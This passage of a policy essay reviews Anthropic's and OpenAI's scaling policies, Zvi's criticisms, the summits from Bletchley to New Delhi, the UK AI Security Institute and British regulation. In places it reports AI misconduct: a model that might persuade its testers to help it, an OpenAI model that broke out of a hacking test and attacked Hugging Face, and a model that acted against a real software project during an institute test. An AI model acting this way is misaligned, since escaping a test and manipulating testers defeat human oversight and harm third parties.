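If the alarm went off and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too sensitive, it could resume after writing a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider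 deleting them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's answer to the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

### Zvi's objections

Zvi gave Anthropic "major kudos" and was impressed that it had promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. He also liked a technical rule under which training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not lower its level, because a thief could remove that training. But he refused to call the document a responsible *scaling* policy. He thought it was closer to a responsible *deployment* policy, because it had firm rules about releasing a model and much weaker ones about creating it.

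Habryka had argued that nothing a model did in a test would really stop Anthropic from training larger ones, because the policy only required better security first, and the company could add that whenever it chose. Zvi largely agreed. He thought that around ASL-4, training itself could become dangerous, even if nobody stole the model and Anthropic never released it. Testers have to read a model's output, for instance, and a sufficiently capable model might persuade them to help it. He also expected such models to find routes that nobody had thought to guard.

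Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could not train past ASL-3 until it had defined ASL-4. A missing definition would have forced a pause, so the argument that nothing would stop training goes a little too far. Christiano counted this requirement among the policy's strengths. Zvi called the undefined level an IOU and approved of the rule that training would stop if Anthropic failed to define it. He still wanted at least a list of warning signs for ASL-4 immediately, because he thought the step from there to something far more dangerous might take much less than a few years. Anthropic could also define ASL-4 on its own terms, since it would write the definition and its own board would approve it.

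Zvi also distrusted the assumption of smooth growth. If a model jumped past the buffer, Anthropic planned to review what had happened and perhaps test more often. He thought such a jump would show that the company's whole picture of how abilities grow was wrong. In his view, it should then treat every model as one level more dangerous than its tests suggested, and ideally stop scaling until it understood why.

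Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, complained that Anthropic's policy gave no probabilities. It called certain failures "unlikely", which could mean one chance in five or one in a million. Zvi wanted at least 99% safety for each step, and preferably 99.9%. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* gives example thresholds. A company could place a model at ASL-3 if its yearly risk before safeguards exceeded 0.0001%, and at ASL-4 if it exceeded 0.01%. Nobody knows how to measure such small risks from AI with confidence, but if a company had to state a number, outsiders could at least dispute it.

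### A step towards law or a substitute for it

At the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he argued that the risks are hard to measure because AI is moving quickly, with the computing power behind it growing eightfold each year. He compared the problem to selling cars when any new model might unexpectedly have a dangerous new ability. He hoped that companies would improve on each other's policies and that governments would turn the best parts into tests and audits with proper oversight.

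Christiano took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, but he expected them to make good regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made it less likely. He thought a lasting worldwide pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but that it would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option.

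The critics thought the policies could do harm even if each was better than nothing. Akash Wasil, who had co-written Control AI's standard for the summit, feared that governments willing to pass something stricter would settle for a rule that lets companies continue until someone proves a model highly dangerous. He thought public attention to AI might not last, and did not want to use it on a weak measure. Habryka disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it implies that companies can scale responsibly and should normally carry on. Campos thought the existing policies were so vague, and so useful for playing down the risks, that people should assume they did more harm than good.

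Zvi agreed with Christiano that the main question in the dispute was whether the policies would make sufficiently good regulation easier or harder. He supported them as an addition to stronger measures but opposed them as a replacement. Anthropic's communication bothered him most, because he thought the company had portrayed people who wanted a pause as extreme. He therefore considered Amodei's speech important and called it a huge step in the right direction.

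The evidence since 2023 favours Amodei and Christiano on this point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies have since begun to write their policies to fit these laws, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of the models it covers from the Californian and European laws. Wasil's argument is harder to test, because nobody can know whether legislators would have passed something stricter without company policies to copy.

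### The policies since 2023

OpenAI answered Zvi's main criticism within two weeks by stating which results would lead to which actions, as he had asked. On 18 December, Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described the finished policy, which OpenAI had renamed the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would score each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and would stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical.

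At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Every company that had filed for Bletchley except Inflection was among them, even Meta. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Meta's policy as mostly saying that the company would not release the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, which is close to the promise Zvi had wanted. The post also warns that Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development, for instance by planning a narrower release. Zvi complained that Meta still did not explain how it would decide whether to release a model.

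Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that several of Zvi's objections had merit. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In March 2025 it withdrew the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, though it also added thresholds above ASL-3 for weapons and for AI research. In the 2026 version, Anthropic pays more attention to danger from the model itself, including the possibility that AI systems inside a company sabotage its safety work. The policy also provides for outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports and publish their findings. Zvi and Campos wanted probabilities, but Anthropic asks developers for "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

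The unconditional promise to pause is gone. Anthropic removed it in February 2026, on the grounds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay for as long as it needs to, unless it loses the lead.
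- All its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It must then match them, and will delay until it can.

This leaves out the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause there too, but it doesn't promise one. Campos had criticised a narrower exception in the 2023 policy because every company can point to a more reckless rival. Zvi agreed, and thought a company that felt forced to race should openly break its policy and accept the consequences, but Anthropic changed the policy instead.

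Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but admitted that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding. An earlier comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had called the company's presentation misleading because the policy never strictly required a pause. Anyone who relied on the 2023 promise therefore had some warning, but Anthropic itself had told the British government that the promise was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

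## Whether the summit succeeded: the verdicts of 2023 and the record since

Zvi called the summit a success mainly because South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two. He thought there was a lot of talk for the amount of action, and that the softened language on the most important issues endangered the real mission. But he still judged the event far better than nothing.

Ian Hogarth, whose Frontier AI Taskforce was about to become the AI Safety Institute, claimed four breakthroughs. First, every signatory of the Bletchley Declaration agreed that AI poses significant risks, when it had been controversial to say that AI's abilities might be advancing faster than safety. Second, leading companies would work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Third, the United States was founding a sister institute, and Singapore had agreed to a partnership. Fourth,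 the next two summits had hosts. Zvi replied that this was the correct thing for the head of the Taskforce to say, and that he would have said the same. He wrote, "These are modest wins, but they are wins indeed."

Lennart Heim, a researcher at GovAI, could compare the result with a list from before the summit. Three months earlier he and his colleague Ben Garfinkel had held a workshop on what it should try to accomplish, and they had settled on six goals:

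- shared statements and commitments by governments
- the beginnings of new international institutions
- a wider audience for British AI policy
- commitments from AI companies
- more awareness of the risks and of the options for governing AI
- a series of annual summits

Heim thought the summit had delivered nearly all of this, though it was too early to judge the third goal. He hoped regulation would come next.

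Zvi was less positive about several items. He found the lack of British policy initiatives noteworthy, and the American executive order had not yet become tangible policy. The existing policies came from AI companies, and he thought little of most of them. He said the summit had undoubtedly raised awareness and considered this the strongest item, but he also called it a red flag because "raising awareness" is often code for not doing anything. He also worried that national security officials, whose support would be badly needed, took only misuse by foreign adversaries seriously.

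### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, signed a letter with trade unions and others that called the summit a lost opportunity, "dominated by big tech". Riekeles and von Thun (2023) made the same complaint three weeks later in *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*. They took the chaos at OpenAI that November as proof that goodwill and self-regulation were not enough. The complaint has some merit, since the companies had written their own safety policies for the summit and the testing agreement gave governments no power to insist on seeing a model.

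Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, also wanted binding requirements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that he called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that could end their way of life and then declined to hurry. Kyle later became the minister responsible.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, agreed that the summit was a reason for optimism. It welcomed testing before release but said that rules would eventually have to apply before training. Elon Musk was unimpressed and posted a "sigh" on social media. Zvi answered "One step at a time" and noted that Musk had still done the interview with Sunak.

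Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, by contrast, backed open-source AI and said that any restriction on it should have to pass a "high bar". This made Zvi think about how much had depended on luck. AI had nothing to do with why Sunak was prime minister and Dowden was not, and Zvi thought the British government could have been "fully anti-helpful, and might still be in the future".

### What Qiu heard in the meetings

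Kanjun Qiu's account, which Zvi called insightful throughout, is more useful than the official summaries for understanding the participants' disagreements. They disagreed about when a model becomes too dangerous to release openly, when to restrict the training of larger models, and which tests a developer must run before release. Zvi thought the first was the right question to ask about open source, because answering it means finding a threshold instead of imposing a total ban or granting permanent permission.

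Many participants treated evaluations as the key to safety, and researchers at the meetings described the practical problems with them. A test usually examines a model alone, but in use the model may be one step in a longer process. Testers struggle to cover many of the risks, and their tasks miss the odd cases that come up in the real world. Zvi replied that evaluations belong in any realistic strategy but cannot be all of it.

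Qiu also reported almost no discussion of AI agents. She guessed that officials couldn't imagine better agents because those of 2023 were so mediocre. Zvi called this an unfortunate oversight, especially for people who planned to rely on evaluations, because he thought agents would become ubiquitous in any plausible future where AI kept improving.

He was right about that. An OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. When Zvi discussed the incident in August 2026 on Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he was surprised that the test environment had internet access and that nobody looked at it for a week. But he was more concerned that the AI systems had tried this at all than about how far they got.

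Qiu found more agreement on liability than she had expected. Participants thought developers should be liable for at least some uses of their models. Zvi strongly agreed, and noted that Biden's executive order had left liability out. He hoped developers would have to buy insurance, and that insurers would charge less to those who could demonstrate safety. Insurers would then act as regulators in practice, and somebody would have to take responsibility for each model.

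### The promises after three years

Governments have kept most of the Bletchley promises in a literal sense. They founded the institutes, held the summits and published the scientific report.

| Promise or gap | Zvi's comment in 2023 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments test new models | "So they welcome it, then", on the companies' praise for the institute | Britain tests models, but companies choose whether to give access |
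| Partner institutes | Britain and the US are the easiest pair | An international network, launched at Seoul |
| Two more summits | Enough to call Bletchley a success | Three held, the last two with little on safety |
| Scientific report | News only because of its chair | Interim version in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| British law on frontier AI (not promised) | The lack of policy is "noteworthy" | None |

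### The AI Safety Institute

The institute was founded to test AI systems "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. It began with £100 million, which Ritchie and colleagues say was far more than the EU or the United States gave its equivalent. A commenter on Zvi's post thought the remit was one of the summit's best results because it explicitly included tests for deception and for models that copy themselves. The government was funding this work before anyone had observed a clear case of deceptive alignment.

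The institute had difficulty getting access to the models. Time reported that Sunak had obtained the original promise of pre-release access when he met the heads of the companies in person, months before the summit. In the spring of 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter relayed Politico's reporting that the companies had largely not kept the promise. Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model on the market, without giving the institute any time to test it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

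One participant in the online debate disputed Politico's report, having heard privately from people at the institute and at one of the companies that it was very wrong and that DeepMind was not the only one. AISI said in 2024 that it had tested "a frontier model" before release and had seen real engagement from the leading companies. That is compatible with Politico's account, since testing one model from one company would be enough to make AISI's claim about testing true. Later that year Clark praised the institute, saying he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as it received a model.

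The institute's early results were not reassuring. In April 2024 it tested already public models on their hacking skills, their knowledge of chemistry and biology, their ability to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards. Some could supply knowledge that would help someone do harm, and basic tricks got past their safeguards. The models still struggled in other areas.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It has since also begun funding research, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project had awarded its first sixty grants, worth £27 million in total. Its tests have also become riskier to run. During one in July 2026, a model acted against a real software project outside the test, though the institute said no harm resulted.

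The institute's access to models still depends on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, examined the arrangement in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, calls the institute's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor the disclosure of incidents. It is also unsettled what happens if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees. Hogarth's second breakthrough therefore happened in the sense that a government now tests frontier models, but a company could still withdraw.

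### The later summits

The first follow-up summit was held in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-host and part of the programme online. The participants agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, though the companies' commitments on safety policies were probably the meeting's most useful result. Only ten governments and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and China was not among them. The declaration also listed innovation and inclusivity as aims alongside safety. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* judged that the event had kept up the momentum of Bletchley, while Semafor saw the much smaller attendance as a sign of "diminishing interest in safety".

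The French government named its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes a near-complete change of subject from the earlier summits. Sixty signatories, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, as Torchio reported in *The Paris Summit* (2025). So neither Seoul nor Paris repeated Bletchley's combination of American and Chinese signatures, which Zvi had valued more than any phrase in the Bletchley declaration.

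Zvi wrote "It's over" in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He now described the earlier meetings as perhaps the most promising development towards international coordination on AI safety. He called the Bletchley Declaration the usual diplomatic drek, but said it had at least acknowledged the risks. He thought the Paris statement was worse than nothing, because it discussed market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity but didn't mention catastrophic risk, safeguards or any of the earlier commitments.

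JD Vance, the American vice president, opened his speech by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Zvi called this madness. According to him, the American delegation demanded that the text leave out existential risk, then refused to sign because of the language on inclusion.

The British government said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Zvi thought this was the right reason, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge researchers who had graded the company policies, thought Britain simply did not want to annoy the Americans.

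Other observers disagreed about how much Paris mattered. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, was glad to see AI safety dropped, as his title shows, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, thought people were overreacting. He wrote that the consensus on AI had been different in each of the previous four years, and that changes this sweeping rarely last. Zvi's own post is less final near the end than at the opening. He says there that he does not consider all future cooperation dead, and that governments could change course quickly as AI advances and crises force them to pay attention.

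*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive turn from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, found it inspiring and surreal. More than 300,000 people came, and he thought it would have been a great success if the leading companies were wrong about what they were building. But hardly anyone came from China, which he called a near-tragedy after Bletchley and Paris. The companies had discussed joint safety measures at Bletchley, at least in private, but in Delhi the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic would not hold hands for a photograph.

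Zvi was used to officials ignoring existential risk, but that week he also read reports that many of them denied AI would become much more capable at all. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, had heard delegates repeat that progress was levelling off and that small models would soon catch up with the largest. In keeping with his fear of a race, Zvi thought these governments would only make matters worse if they understood enough to demand their own share of superintelligence but not enough to see the danger. He concluded that their denial might be for the best unless the world could cooperate to stop or manage superintelligence.

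Zvi's 2023 verdict looks weakest in treating further meetings as a sign of progress. The two promised summits took place, but he concluded that the second had coordinated governments against safety. Each host set its own agenda, and nothing agreed at Bletchley obliged France or India to keep existential or even catastrophic risk on the agenda.

### The scientific report

Governments also agreed at Bletchley to commission a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. Zvi wrote that this would have been "the opposite of news" without Yoshua Bengio as its chair. Bengio has warned about extinction from AI for years, so choosing him made a bland survey less likely. An interim version came out at the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi meeting.

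The series has therefore continued despite the change of subject at the summits, but the summits have made little use of it. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the Paris statement does not even mention the report. Ó hÉigeartaigh said it was discussed in a small hotel room away from the main site. Bengio said politely that science showed major risks and that the summit had missed the opportunity to face them.

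The United Nations now has its own scientific panel. The UN secretary-general said in New Delhi that the panel would work towards "science-led governance", but Forster (2026) reports that the American delegation there warned against centralised control of AI.

### British law

Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation continued under the next government. In February 2024 his ministers conceded that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but thought existing regulators were enough for now. Labour then won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. It repeated the intention in its first King's Speech but did not firmly commit to a bill in that session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing American investment.

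At the Paris summit, Kyle said that Britain would regulate and would force companies to give the institute their models for testing. Zvi's post included the promise as one of the few pieces of good news. Computing's *IT Essentials* noted that a Labour source soon described the bill as "properly in the background". In October 2026 the government announced measures against AI risks, including changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). But that same month *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

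The MPs' committee said in November that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, several of which correspond to requests made at or around Bletchley. No law gives the institute access to models, requires developers to produce evidence of safety before release, or lets the government halt a deployment. Rules on incident reporting, liability and companies' internal use of models are missing or inadequate.

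In his post on Paris, Zvi had written that voluntary commitments can work only if few companies matter, those companies are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and somebody can step in before it is too late. He thought only the first condition more or less held. The committee's proposals would help with the last two, at least in Britain. But the most advanced developers are mostly American and Chinese, and the committee admits that British law cannot reach them.

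Zvi also thought Paris vindicated those who had wanted to pass regulation while it was still politically possible. In November 2023, for example, the British government had the public's support, the world's attention and the first AI safety institute, but it chose to wait to regulate until it understood the technology better.

### Zvi's views in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Zvi wanted much more than another summit. In the August podcast, he rejected Ball's claim that "even moderate prudence" would probably make things go extraordinarily well. He thought good odds would require far more, including almost unprecedented international cooperation.

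The easiest first step he proposed was a waiver from antitrust law, so that AI companies could test each other's models and make safety agreements without their lawyers blocking them. He then wanted the same channels opened to China, and the physical groundwork laid for checking that everyone keeps to an agreement. He still preferred liability to detailed rules, and now suggested that a developer should be strictly liable, perhaps criminally, if its AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. He opposed laws that prescribe how to train a model, because governments are slow to repeal bad requirements.

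He had also moved closer to PauseAI's objection of 2023. The testing agreement at Bletchley covered models that companies planned to release. Zvi now thought that delaying releases was the wrong way to slow AI down, because it might not slow development and would widen the gap between what companies use internally and what the public can see. He was most afraid of unreleased models that build their own successors, in a cycle that shrinks from a month to a week. To prevent that, he said, governments or companies would have to restrict training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. He was not yet calling for a global pause, but said that large-scale automation of AI research was one development that would lead him to call for one.
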